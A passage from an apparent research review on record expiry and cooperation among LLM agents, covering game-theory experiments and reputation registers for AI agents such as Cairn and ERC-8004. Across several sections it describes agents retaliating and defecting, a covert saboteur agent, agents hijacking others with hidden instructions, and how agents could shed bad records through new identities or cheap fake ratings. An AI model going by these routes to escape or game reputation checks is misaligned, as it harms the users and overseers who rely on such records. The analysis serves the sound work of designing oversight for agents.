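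The invented past was false, and an agent that believed such a record would be easy to cheat. An honest version would delete only the bad entries from the real record. The experiment didn't test this, and it might not help much where cooperation had already collapsed, because few good entries would remain. Good conduct long ago also had little effect when recent rounds had gone badly. With 40 invented good rounds followed by 40 real ones, Gemma and Llama-4-Scout cooperated only 11 or 12 percent of the time.

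### What the agents wrote

The other possible remedy is to leave the record unchanged and change how agents reason about it. The researchers searched more than 378,000 pieces of written reasoning for forward-looking words ("future", "reputation", "forgive") and for backward-looking or cautious ones ("betray", "risk", "pattern"). When agents could see 80 rounds, forward-looking words made up 50 percent of the matches in the ten settings where cooperation held and 34 percent in the other 18.

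In a separate count, words about betrayal and danger were about as common when agents could see 80 rounds as when they could see two, which suggests that the agents did not become more hostile. But words about trust and cooperation became rarer, falling by 57 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. For example, when Gemma could see two rounds of the trust game, it switched to cooperation to break a run of defections. When it could see 80, it wrote in its reasoning that its partner always defected, and it settled for 4 points a round.

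These counts are weak evidence about causes, because some of the difference in vocabulary may result from the agents' behaviour rather than explain it. The forward-looking list includes phrases such as "maintain cooperation", which an agent is likely to write when it is already cooperating. The backward-looking list includes "consistently", which agents also used to praise a partner's steady cooperation.

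Some models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, kept cooperating even though they mentioned past defections in up to 90 percent of their reasoning. An agent that can do this doesn't need its partner's record to expire in order to cooperate.

The researchers also tried to change a model's reasoning directly. They collected reasoning from the public goods game, had another model score how forward-looking it was, and trained Mistral-7B on about 1,750 of the best examples. With 80 rounds of history visible, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50 to almost 100 percent. Cooperation also rose in three games that were not in the training data, from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, from 85 to 100 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 17 to 96 in the traveler's dilemma. At some other history lengths in the traveler's dilemma, between an eighth and a quarter of the runs still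 collapsed into defection. The model's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding barely changed.

This is an impressive improvement, but it is unclear what the model learned. The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98 percent of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. The trained copies also played only each other. An agent that cooperates whatever the record contains does not deter cheating, so the training might have removed deterrence along with the grudges.

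### Does it help to think less?

In another version of the experiment, the prompt told agents to give their move without explanation. When agents could see 80 past rounds, cooperation was higher than in the original version in 17 of the 28 settings, lower in four and the same in seven. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate in the trust game rose from 7 to 100 percent. The researchers suggest that written reasoning lets agents list old defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

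Without reasoning, though, many agents repeated the same move, and it wasn't always the cooperative one. Gemma never contributed in the public goods game, where it had contributed 53 percent of the time with reasoning. With two visible rounds in the traveler's dilemma, Llama-4-Scout cooperated in under 1 percent of its moves, compared with 99 percent when it reasoned. Written reasoning makes the drop in cooperation with longer memory worse in some models, but it can't be the only cause. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97 to 25 percent as its memory grew.

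*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), a smaller project by two high-school students, found similar habits. Small open models played 100 rounds with the full history in view and answered with a single letter. With a fixed partner, a Qwen model cooperated in every round and a Gemma model in 93 percent, but Microsoft's Phi cooperated in only 28 percent. Qwen's cooperation looks more like a fixed habit than forgiveness, because its partner never defected.

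### When only one side forgets

An agent can shorten its own memory without anyone else's agreement, so it matters whether forgetting increases cooperation when only one agent does it. The researchers paired an agent that saw the past two rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, two short-memory Gemma agents cooperated 51 percent of the time, a mixed pair 28 percent and two long-memory agents 10 percent. Within the mixed pair, the short-memory agent cooperated in 38 percent of its moves and its partner in 18 percent.

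Having only one agent forget thus restored some cooperation, but that agent gave more than it received. Some of that gap may arise because the long-memory agent appears to have always played the role that can gain by cheating.

In the public goods game, where all players are in the same position, the results depended on the model. When one short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent played with two long-memory agents, it contributed 38 percent of the time and they contributed 5 percent. The researchers describe distrust spreading from long-memory agents to the whole group, which fits the results for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral but not Llama-4-Scout. Llama-4-Scout groups contributed 83 percent of the time when all three agents had short memories, 90 percent when two had long memories, and 46 percent when all three did.

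When the side that forgets does lose out, the argument for a rule that binds everyone is much the same as for the lenders in Elul and Gottardi's model.

### Records about strangers

The agents in *The Memory Curse* differ greatly from those that would use a shared register. All seven models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. They played only copies of themselves, which can hide how badly different agents cooperate. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), cooperative strategies from the newer Claude 4.6 cooperated 99 percent of the time with each other but only 30 percent with aggressive strategies from the same model. Agents in *The Memory Curse* also remembered only the pair's most recent dealings, so good and bad entries dropped out at the same age and no agent could look up a stranger.

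*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a shared register. Two of its researchers also worked on *The Memory Curse*. It used the same four games but mixed six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In some runs, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. In others, they met new partners every round and saw what those partners had recently done to other agents. The scores below run from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates.

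| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single encounter with no record | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| New partners, with their recent moves visible | 0.32 |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' histories also visible | 0.23 |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 |
| Contracts that attach payments to moves | 0.80 |

Reputation was little more than half as effective as repeated play. Clark and colleagues' theory predicts that richer histories should help, because they distinguish an agent that punished a cheat from one that cheated, but all six models scored lower with the extra context. The drop is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages, and Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that the way they wrote out the histories may have caused it. A register that stores the right context can still fail if its readers don't use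 it well.

The agents seem to have used the records mainly to punish. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time when their partner had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. That may partly reflect timing, since partners without a history appear only in the first round, before anyone has had a bad experience. Still, if a good record earns less trust than no record, agents have less reason to avoid defecting, or to return to cooperating after they have defected.

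Some of the failure to cooperate came before agents had any record to read. In the first round with changing partners, every model outside the Gemini family defected at least half the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Letting records expire can't help much when agents defect from the start.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the window between two, three and four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. Results among strangers were better with shorter windows, but window length made no difference between regular partners. This doesn't contradict *The Memory Curse*, in which most models also cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma at those lengths. The benefit among strangers is harder to interpret, because cooperation also improved when another round was less likely, which in theory should make cheating more attractive. The researchers have no firm explanation for either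 result.

### Gossip as a shared record

Agents can do much better when their shared record contains judgments as well as moves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a donation game in which one agent can give something up to provide another with a larger benefit. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't return the favour. After each encounter, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors read these messages before deciding whether to give.

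If the game never ends, such messages can in theory sustain cooperation among selfish agents whenever the discount factor is at least the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If a gift takes 1 point from the giver and adds 5 to the recipient, the discount factor needs to be only 0.2. But it is also stable for everyone to ignore the gossip and give nothing, so cooperation isn't guaranteed.

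Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never gave anything, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8 percent of the time. Gossip consistently raised cooperation across the eight models tested. Agents gradually stopped giving to those who kept defecting. They also compared messages with their own experience, which limited the damage from false reports. Good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the written messages.

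A difference in the records may partly explain why this result seems to contradict *CoopEval*. An agent in *CoopEval* saw only a stranger's past moves and had to work out whether a defection was justified. In the gossip study, someone who had been there made that judgment. The studies also used different games and mostly different models, which may also contribute to the difference in results.

Reasoning models followed the incentives more closely than ordinary chat models did. They gave when a good reputation would benefit them and held back when nobody would hear about their generosity, while chat models often gave even when it wasn't in their interest. A record therefore seems to deter reasoning models roughly as economists would expect. However, the evidence on exclusion concerns agents that kept defecting, so it doesn't show whether the group would take back one that had reformed.

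### Do the results carry over to newer models?

There seems to be no direct replication of *The Memory Curse* with stronger models, and an older test of memory length had a different result. According to Tewolde and colleagues, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that the length of the visible history made no difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The opponents in that study were programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They never retaliated, so a feud could not build up, which may be why a long memory did no harm.

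Models also differ widely in how readily they forgive. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated from then on. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving than people.

Whether newer models cooperate more than older ones varies by developer. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent.

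The last round of a game of known length is a good test of deterrence, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Google's newest models cooperated until the last round and then all defected, while Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round. A record that expired too soon would probably change the behaviour of the Google models more. The best retention period may therefore depend on which models use the register, and it could change with the next model release.

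### Forgiving words and forgiving acts

None of these experiments let old entries fade gradually, so there is no direct evidence on whether decay works better for AI agents than a sharp cut-off. Two studies are relevant to whether one could make agents more forgiving without altering their records.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, pushed a small Qwen model's internal activity in a direction associated with forgiveness as it wrote. Another model rated its answers as more forgiving, but in several of the games the Qwen model's choices became less forgiving. In a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30 of $100. It had been more willing to invest without the push. This is another reason to be wary of counting cooperative words in an agent's reasoning.

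*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested four much newer models. The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each apologise to the other, then asked both for their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had cheated it, then kept defecting even when the partner cooperated. In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also offer compensation by taking on part of the other's penalty. After one agent had cheated, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation when the model was GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3.

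The game ended after that one move, and the compensation had no effect on any later payoff, so this is a modest test of reform. It is still relevant to whether a register should remove an entry early when the offender makes amends, as the British one does for debtors who pay within a month. Early removal makes sense only for agents whose payments predict what they do next, which was true of two of the four models in this experiment.

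## What do reputation systems built for AI agents forget?

Several reputation systems for AI agents are designed to forget, and in at least one, a bad day loses most of its effect on the score within nine days. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a shared register that agents can consult before they use a data source, a software tool or another agent. They can add their own rating afterwards. Cairn is already running, and its scoring formula is public, so anyone can work out how long an offence counts.

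### How Cairn computes a score

An agent rates whatever it has used from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). It also gives the rating a weight of up to 1 for the strength of the evidence. Direct use gets full weight, and looking at a tool without running it gets half. For each agent or tool, the formula uses two running totals, G for good evidence and B for bad. A rating s with weight w adds w × s to G and w × (1 − s) to B, and both totals halve every three days. The score comes from three lines:

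m = (1 + G) ÷ (2 + G + B)

c = (G + B) ÷ (G + B + 3)

score = c × m + (1 − c) × 0.5

The average rating, m, includes one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one so that a single report can't push it to either extreme. The confidence, c, starts at 0 and approaches 1 as evidence builds up. The last line pulls the score towards a neutral 0.5, more strongly when confidence is low. An agent that nobody has rated scores exactly 0.5 with zero confidence, so users can tell it apart from one known to be average.

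Suppose a new agent gets one rating of 0 at full weight. Then m is 1/3, c is 1/4 and the score is 0.458, so one complaint lowers the score only slightly. Eight such ratings at once lower it to 0.21. The table shows what happens if nobody rates the agent again.

| Days since the eight ratings | Bad evidence left | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
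| 6 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 18 | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

After nine days without new reports, the eight complaints together weigh as much as one fresh complaint. By default, Cairn also excludes anything with confidence below 0.3 from its recommendations, and this agent falls below that threshold after about eight days. Forgetting makes the agent unknown again but doesn't give it a good reputation.

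### Three days and seven years

In the United States, a default stays on a credit file for seven years, though credit scores give it less weight as it ages. A Cairn rating loses 99 percent of its weight in 20 days. But a borrower who pays monthly makes only 84 payments in seven years, and a busy agent may handle that many requests in an hour, so 20 days can include far more dealings for the agent than seven years do for the borrower.

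The short half-life also suits what Cairn mostly rates, because tools break, websites change their formats and developers abandon projects. Last month's rating may describe something that no longer exists. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) argues more generally that the speed of forgetting has to match the speed of the network. A social media post has a half-life of minutes to months, while a scientific paper has one of years.

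Praise and complaints fade from Cairn at the same rate. Neither theory supports this, since Elul and Gottardi would keep the praise, and Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo would often delete it before the complaints. Equal fading is probably harmless where most strangers are worth trying.

A Cairn rating gains weight only when new evidence arrives, not when somebody reads it, and this feature works well against grudge lock-in. Chard and colleagues contrast it with MemoryBank, a private memory system for agents that strengthens a memory each time the agent recalls it. Under MemoryBank's rule, an agent that kept recalling an old betrayal might never forget it.

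Cairn's scores decay, but the ratings behind them never expire. They stay in a permanent log, where users can still look them up. Users who store an old score instead of requesting a new one won't see it fade either. However, bad records are already harder to find than good ones when searching the register by task description. In the researchers' searches, the tool that an agent had actually used for the task appeared in the top five results 34 percent of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, and 72 percent of the time otherwise. The written reports of failures resembled the task descriptions less than the reports of successes did.

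### Agents that turn bad

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in simulations, averaging each result over 100 runs. Agents repeatedly chose a partner, got a right or wrong answer and rated the partner, honestly or not. The researchers replaced the 3 in the confidence formula with 5, so limited evidence counted slightly less than in the live system.

Some simulated agents answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. The register caught 95 percent of them before the simulation ended, and caught the rest in longer runs. If users chose partners in proportion to their scores, a caught agent got few requests. Its bad ratings then faded, users tried it again, and new bad ratings followed. With the live settings, an agent with eight fresh complaints would get about a quarter as many requests as one with eight perfect ratings. Nine days later, it would get more than half as many, provided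 the good agent had kept its score up.

Each time people return to one of these agents, some users get a wrong answer. The agents never improved, so every new trial was wasted, but users would have returned in the same way to a tool that its developer had repaired.

### When nobody gives a second chance

The register's ability to identify liars depended heavily on how users chose partners. The researchers measured that ability with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a test catches most liars and rarely accuses anyone else. F1 was 1.00 when users chose at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to scores. It fell to 0.07 when users accepted only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and confidence of at least 0.2. This filter cut off requests to suspected agents, so nobody produced the ratings that would have confirmed the suspicion.

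The liars didn't necessarily do more damage, because a filter that stops requests also prevents wrong answers. But applied strictly, the filter shuts out any agent without recent ratings, because confidence in that agent is too low. Letting a bad record fade doesn't help its owner under such a filter. With the simulated settings, even an agent with eight perfect ratings would fail the test after about eight days without a new one.

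### False accusations

The score also depends on most raters being honest. When dishonest agents gave every partner a 0, the register wrongly flagged almost no honest agents as long as the dishonest ones were a clear minority, but it flagged nearly all the honest agents as the dishonest share approached half. Because the score is an average, an honest agent with plenty of evidence scores about 0.7 if 30 percent of raters falsely give it a 0, and about 0.5 if half do. Groups that praised each other and condemned outsiders also escaped detection once they were in the majority.

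Slander fades in days if the accusers stop, so a false record isn't permanent, but the ratings that would have defended the agent fade too. After 30 days, a thousand perfect ratings weigh slightly less than one fresh rating. If an agent with that history has been idle since, ten false complaints bring its score down to about 0.23, compared with about 0.99 without decay. The accusers need a majority only among recent raters, which is much easier to get than a majority among all raters.

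### Lowering a score is different from forgetting

Designers use the word "decay" for several different things. *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for choosing which agents should join a team. Its "reputation decay mechanism" lowers an agent's reputation when other agents judge its work to be poor. This punishes poor work but doesn't take time into account, so an agent that fails and then sits idle for a year comes back with the same reputation.

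The formula also seems to contain a mistake. According to the text, worse work should lose an agent more reputation. As printed, though, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.025 if its work scores 0.5 out of 1, but only 0.005 if the work scores 0.1.

Lou and colleagues offer agents a second chance without erasing their records. When the system chooses agents, it gives a bonus to those it has rarely picked, and the bonus grows as other agents get more turns. An agent with a bad record can therefore get another try. Someone who cares only about redemption might prefer this to forgetting, because users lose no information.

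Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents lowers an agent's trust score while it is silent, an effect called "decay". In a Microsoft blog post, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, mosiddi (2026) explains that an agent trusted last week but silent since "gradually becomes untrusted". The penalty is milder than this suggests. On the toolkit's scale of 0 to 1,000, an idle agent loses nothing for a week and at most 46 points by day 30, according to Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*. Floors then stop a well-regarded agent from falling far. This decay reduces old trust but does not help an agent with a bad record.

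Two systems that discount old evidence can still treat an offender very differently. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. The protocol shrinks good and bad evidence in the same proportion, including the imaginary starting ratings, so an idle agent's expected score stays the same and only the confidence in it falls. An agent with an expected score of 0.1 stays at 0.1 however long it idles, whereas in Cairn it would drift back to 0.5. How a system scores an agent when most of its evidence is old therefore matters as much as the half-life.

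### Waiting it out or earning it back

Some systems make recovery depend on good conduct. *MiniRep* (2026), which weighs the opinions of agents debating a question, moves an agent's recent quality record 30 percent of the way towards the quality of a worse proposal but only 8 percent of the way towards that of a better one. After one bad proposal, an agent needs eight or nine proposals at its old standard to recover half the loss. *DynaTrust* (2026) is harsher because it targets sleeper agents, which behave well until something triggers them. One clearly malicious act can destroy an agent's trust score, and only a long run of good interactions restores it.

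Requiring an agent to earn back trust is a better test of reform than making it wait, but the agent can only earn trust if someone will work with it. If users filter agents strictly by reputation, this requirement can amount to a permanent ban.

At the other extreme, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) models parties that cooperate and compete at once, and good conduct alone is not enough to restore trust. A serious violation by a party with a clean record causes reputational damage of 0.6, which limits any later trust in it to 0.4 out of 1. The damage fades by about 3 percent a period, so the limit takes 23 periods to rise to 0.7, however well the offender behaves. This is close to a fixed-length penalty, and it stops an offender from quickly regaining trust through a burst of small favours.

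Weighting failures more heavily than successes lowers the trust scores of honest agents that make mistakes. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) combines gradual forgetting with a heavier penalty for failure. If each failure counts three times as much as a success, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time settles at a trust score of 0.75. Faster forgetting doesn't change that score, because old mistakes clear sooner but new ones keep arriving at the same rate.

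Microsoft's toolkit mixes the two approaches according to the offence. An ordinary policy violation takes 50 points off one part of the score, and an agent that follows the rules regains 10 points a day. Violations drop out of the calculation after seven days or 1,000 actions, whichever covers more. The part of the score that tracks suspicious behaviour resets to 500 after 30 days without an incident, which presumably helps only agents below 500. A quarantined agent stays quarantined until a person reinstates it, and it then restarts at 300, on probation. The guide gives no reason for these numbers, but the toolkit is at least right to let a failed task and a suspected attack fade on different schedules.

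### Designs that leave the period open

Other proposals, such as *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), discount old records but don't specify the rate. In that paper's system, agents caught reporting dishonestly lose part of a deposit and some reputation. The system can also exclude them from future teams, but the paper sets no date for their return. The system's permanent ledger mostly records problems, because it saves reputation changes only when they follow a dispute or an alert.

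*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) keeps a separate record for each kind of work, so that skill at debugging isn't taken as skill at security audits. It weighs evidence by its age and by how rigorously someone checked the work, but again doesn't specify how fast evidence loses weight with age. Breaches of integrity reduce the score directly and lead to stricter checks later, and an entry can show that someone disputed or reversed it. In the paper's example, a breach during a security audit goes on the agent's security record. Separate records make sense for skill, but an agent that cheats on audits may well cheat at debugging too.

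Two drafts of internet standards, each from a single author at a company in the field, make opposite choices. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) uses true expiry, with a strict 90-day window. A failed transaction counts fully on day 89 and not at all a few days later. Successes disappear on the same schedule, and an agent with no recent history scores 0 out of 1,000, the same as an agent that always fails, so it gains little from having its record cleared. The score also determines how much of a payment the marketplace holds back until delivery, from all of it at a score of 0 to a quarter at 1,000, so a low-scoring agent can still work, but on worse terms.

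The *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) explicitly models trust scores for agents on credit bureaus, and invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion to supply them. The draft recommends that a score be no more than 30 seconds old when an agent makes a purchase, and no more than 24 hours old when it only reads information. These limits apply to the time since the score was last calculated. Credit reporting has a rule that removes old defaults, but the draft sets no retention period for bad conduct, so a newly calculated score can still include an offence from ten years ago.

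| Design | What time alone does to a bad record |
|---|---|
| Cairn (Chard and colleagues) | Halves its weight every three days; the score returns to neutral |
| DRF (Lou and colleagues) | Nothing |
| *Deliberative Curation* | Lowers confidence in the score but not the score |
| *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* | Reduces the damage by about 3 percent a period |
| Microsoft | Removes violations after 7 days or 1,000 actions; quarantine lasts until a person ends it |
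| Hu and colleagues | Reduces its weight at an unspecified rate |
| AgentReputation (Chishti and colleagues) | Reduces its weight at an unspecified rate |
| SwarmScore (Stone) | Removes it after 90 days |
| AGTP (Hood) | Left to whoever computes the score |

### One attack among many good days

Most of these systems measure how well an agent does its job. Stone lists safety behaviour and honesty among the things SwarmScore doesn't measure. Cairn's field study suggests what such a register usually contains. In it, a language model rated 14,966 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About a tenth of the agents scored badly, mostly for low effort and self-promotion. Only 18 comments contained an attempt to hijack other agents with hidden instructions. Cairn rates such an attack 0, the same rating that an honest rater in the simulations gave a wrong answer.

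To see how this affects deterrence, suppose an agent handles one request a day, always gets a perfect rating, and has a steady score of 0.72. One day it attacks its user instead and gets a 0. Its score falls to 0.63 that day, which still passes the strict filter from the simulations, and is back to 0.71 nine days later. If users send it requests in proportion to its score, it loses about 0.6 of a day's requests in total, so it gains from any attack worth more to it than that.

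Lengthening the half-life from three days to 90 hardly helps. The attacker's total loss rises only to about one day's requests, because the attack stays in the average for longer but makes up a smaller share of it. But an agent that handles 100 requests a day loses only about one request. In any score of this kind, one attack cancels roughly one good deed. A register meant to deter attacks therefore has to weigh them more heavily than good deeds or exclude attackers for a time, and the retention period matters only once it does one of these.

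The reason for fast decay is also weaker for attacks than for broken tools. A broken tool produces new ratings every day until somebody fixes it, so the register loses little by forgetting the old ones. An agent that attacks once a month leaves no new evidence between attacks and can wait for the old evidence to fade. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* notes that catching parties that repeatedly build up a reputation and then exploit it requires comparing their recent behaviour with their longer record. The register's memory must therefore be longer than the cycle. However, a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and an attack by the old version may then reveal little about the new one.

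Slow forgetting didn't stop AI agents from recognising a saboteur in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026). Five language-model agents negotiated 20 times over different projects, while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. After each negotiation, the agents updated their trust in one another. In one version, they reported good and bad evidence about each partner, and older evidence lost a tenth of its weight each time. The honest agents then trusted the saboteur least in 89.5 to 95.4 percent of assessments, depending on the model and its instructions. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the saboteur never reformed and the agents got fresh evidence after every negotiation.

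The agents recognised the saboteur mostly because it lacked praise. Their trust in honest partners rose from 0.5 to between 0.75 and 0.80, but stayed near 0.5 for the saboteur, because they recorded far less bad evidence about it than good evidence about the others. If this pattern is typical of covert obstruction, deleting old praise would make saboteurs harder to spot, while deleting old complaints would change little.

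Open attacks raise a problem that the saboteur did not, because the victim may retaliate. None of the scoring formulas above accounts for who attacked first. In Cairn, a victim could explain its retaliation in the written reason that accompanies a rating, but the score ignores that text, so the original attacker can rate a retaliating victim 0, the same rating the attacker received. The formula also treats accidents no differently from deliberate attacks. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks whether an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should go on a permanent blacklist, and leaves the question open. A three-day half-life avoids permanent blacklisting, but it makes the penalty for a deliberate attack fade as quickly as the penalty for an accident.

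## Can an AI agent's record be made to expire, or be escaped before it does?

The scoring rules in the previous section work only if an agent keeps its name and other agents rely on the register. An agent that returns under a new name escapes its record before the record expires. If an agent's partners keep their own copies, the record can outlast its expiry date in the register.

### Coming back under a new name

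Identity replacement means escaping a bad record by returning under a new name or account, and it is much easier for software than for a borrower. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose good reputation brings in business. In each round, the agent either does its work for a fee or steals some of the money its customers entrusted to it. If it steals, it has to pay for a new identity, which attracts little business.

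In the simplest version, reputations change so slowly that one can treat them as fixed. Honesty then pays if

(f − ak)v ÷ (1 − β) ≥ (θ − k)v − C + β(f − ak)v₀ ÷ (1 − β)

The agent has v dollars of business now and would have v₀ under a new identity. On each dollar of business, it earns a fee of f and could steal θ. Restarting costs C, and the discount factor is β. The agent may also have to put down a deposit of k per dollar of business, which it forfeits if it cheats. Each dollar tied up in the deposit costs an amount a per round.

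Suppose an agent handles $1,000 a round, earns $60 in fees and could steal $700. The discount factor is 0.9, a new identity costs $50, and the new identity handles only $10 a round. The proportions come from Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples. The first two rows of the table follow from the formula. The last two add an invented assumption that the new identity wins back all the old business after ten rounds.

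| | Staying honest | Cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit | $600 | $655 |
| $200 deposit | $540 | $455 |
| No deposit, business returns after ten rounds | $600 | $842 |
| $200 deposit, business returns after ten rounds | $540 | $623 |

A deposit of about $79 is enough to keep the agent honest if the new identity never recovers, but the deposit has to be about $304 if the identity recovers after ten rounds.

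Keeping the mark on the old name for longer would change none of these figures, because the agent has already abandoned that name. In practice, the record lasts only as long as a newcomer needs to win customers' trust, whatever the official retention period. A register can lengthen that wait by making trust harder for newcomers to earn, but this also delays honest newcomers. In Cairn, taking a new name immediately restores a score that would take more than a week to recover through decay.

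In this example, the agents trusted with the most business have the most to gain from cheating. Each dollar of business is worth 60 cents in future fees and 70 cents if stolen, so only the cost of restarting keeps small agents honest. Without a deposit, cheating becomes profitable once an agent handles about $446 a round. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would value the future fees at $1.20 per dollar of business and stay honest however much it handled.

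An offender is sometimes better off keeping its old name, since its score gets worse but it keeps its long track record. Gatta and colleagues show that, for a given value of future business, an agent has more reason to cheat if more of its reputation survives. When they solved the full model numerically, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations if it forced the agent to start again. In Cairn, one attack barely lowers the score of an agent with many good ratings, so such an attacker would do better to keep its name.

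### What deposits can and can't do

A deposit deters cheating even if nobody remembers the offence, so a market that uses deposits can keep records for less time. Deposits may also help an agent with a bad record redeem itself, because it could put down a larger deposit instead of waiting for the record to expire. Chishti and colleagues suggest something similar for unproven agents. In their example, an agent whose security work has passed only automated checks is either turned down for an important audit or has to put down a large deposit.

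Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the deposit never makes an honest agent work harder and may make it work less hard, because tying up money makes extra business less profitable. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the deposit would reduce the problem.

Somebody also has to decide who cheated. In the model, an agent that cheats always loses its deposit. If it lost the $200 only half the time, cheating in the second row of the table would be worth $555 and would pay again. A false accusation costs an honest agent its deposit immediately, and letting the record expire later doesn't return the money.

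*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, limits the total trust that honest agents extend to any part of a network. According to the paper, an operator in that part of the network cannot raise the total by creating more identities. This makes new identities less useful, though an honest newcomer still needs someone to trust it first.

Another approach is to make penalties harder to escape. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a central account that links an agent's identities on different blockchains. If the agent unlinks an identity after a penalty, the penalty stays with the central account, whereas good reputation counts only while the link is active. However, this apparently doesn't stop the agent's owner from opening a new central account.

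### A register that can't delete

A blockchain is a database that many computers maintain together, so no single participant can remove an old entry. Chishti and colleagues consider this an advantage. If an operator runs its own log, digital signatures can prove that the entries are genuine, but the operator can still delete the ones it doesn't like.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registers of AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, has been running since January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May. Most were placeholders, and one Ethereum transaction registered 182 agents at once, which shows how easy it can be to get a new name.

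The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) listed as a security feature the fact that nobody could delete the pointers on the blockchain. These pointed to ratings in files that reviewers published elsewhere. A later version, from Ethereum, put the scores on the blockchain as well and let reviewers revoke them.

Xiong and colleagues explain that when a reviewer revokes a score, the registry marks it as revoked and leaves it out of the average, but anyone can still find it. Only the reviewer can revoke a score, so an offender who has reformed depends on the victim's goodwill. The offender can attach a reply, such as proof of a refund, but this doesn't change the average. Scores don't expire or lose weight over time, so a complaint from 2026 will count as much in 2036 as it did on the first day, unless the reviewer revokes it.

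The explanation for a score may not last as long as the score itself. The blockchain stores the number and two short labels, while the details are in a separate file that may be on an ordinary website. If that file disappears, a reader can still see that an agent got a 0 but may not be able to tell whether it attacked someone, made a mistake or retaliated.

Permanence is especially harmful when false entries are cheap. According to Xiong and colleagues, fabricating or destroying a reputation typically costs between a quarter of a cent and six cents, depending on the blockchain. The registry accepts almost any number as a score and takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0. The same weakness helps offenders offset bad ratings. *AgentValve* reports that one top rating can lift the median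 rated agent above 90 on each of the three blockchains.

*AgentValve* also reports that over 98 percent of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers as probably coordinated, depending on the blockchain. They checked whether accounts got their first money from the same source, so they may also have flagged honest users of the same platform. But even if the true share is much lower, the registry permanently stores many ratings that nobody should rely on.

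Users of the registry could ignore old entries, since the blockchain dates them. But anyone who did so alone would give up information that rivals still use, which is also why lenders don't voluntarily ignore old credit records.

Cryptography might allow a form of expiry on a permanent ledger. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes proofs that confirm one fact without revealing the record behind it. An agent could perhaps prove that it had no confirmed offence in the past two years without revealing anything older. This would work only if outsiders couldn't read the ledger directly. The rules would also have to set the period partners can ask about, since partners could otherwise ask about the past ten years and assume the worst of any agent that refused to answer.

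### Private logs

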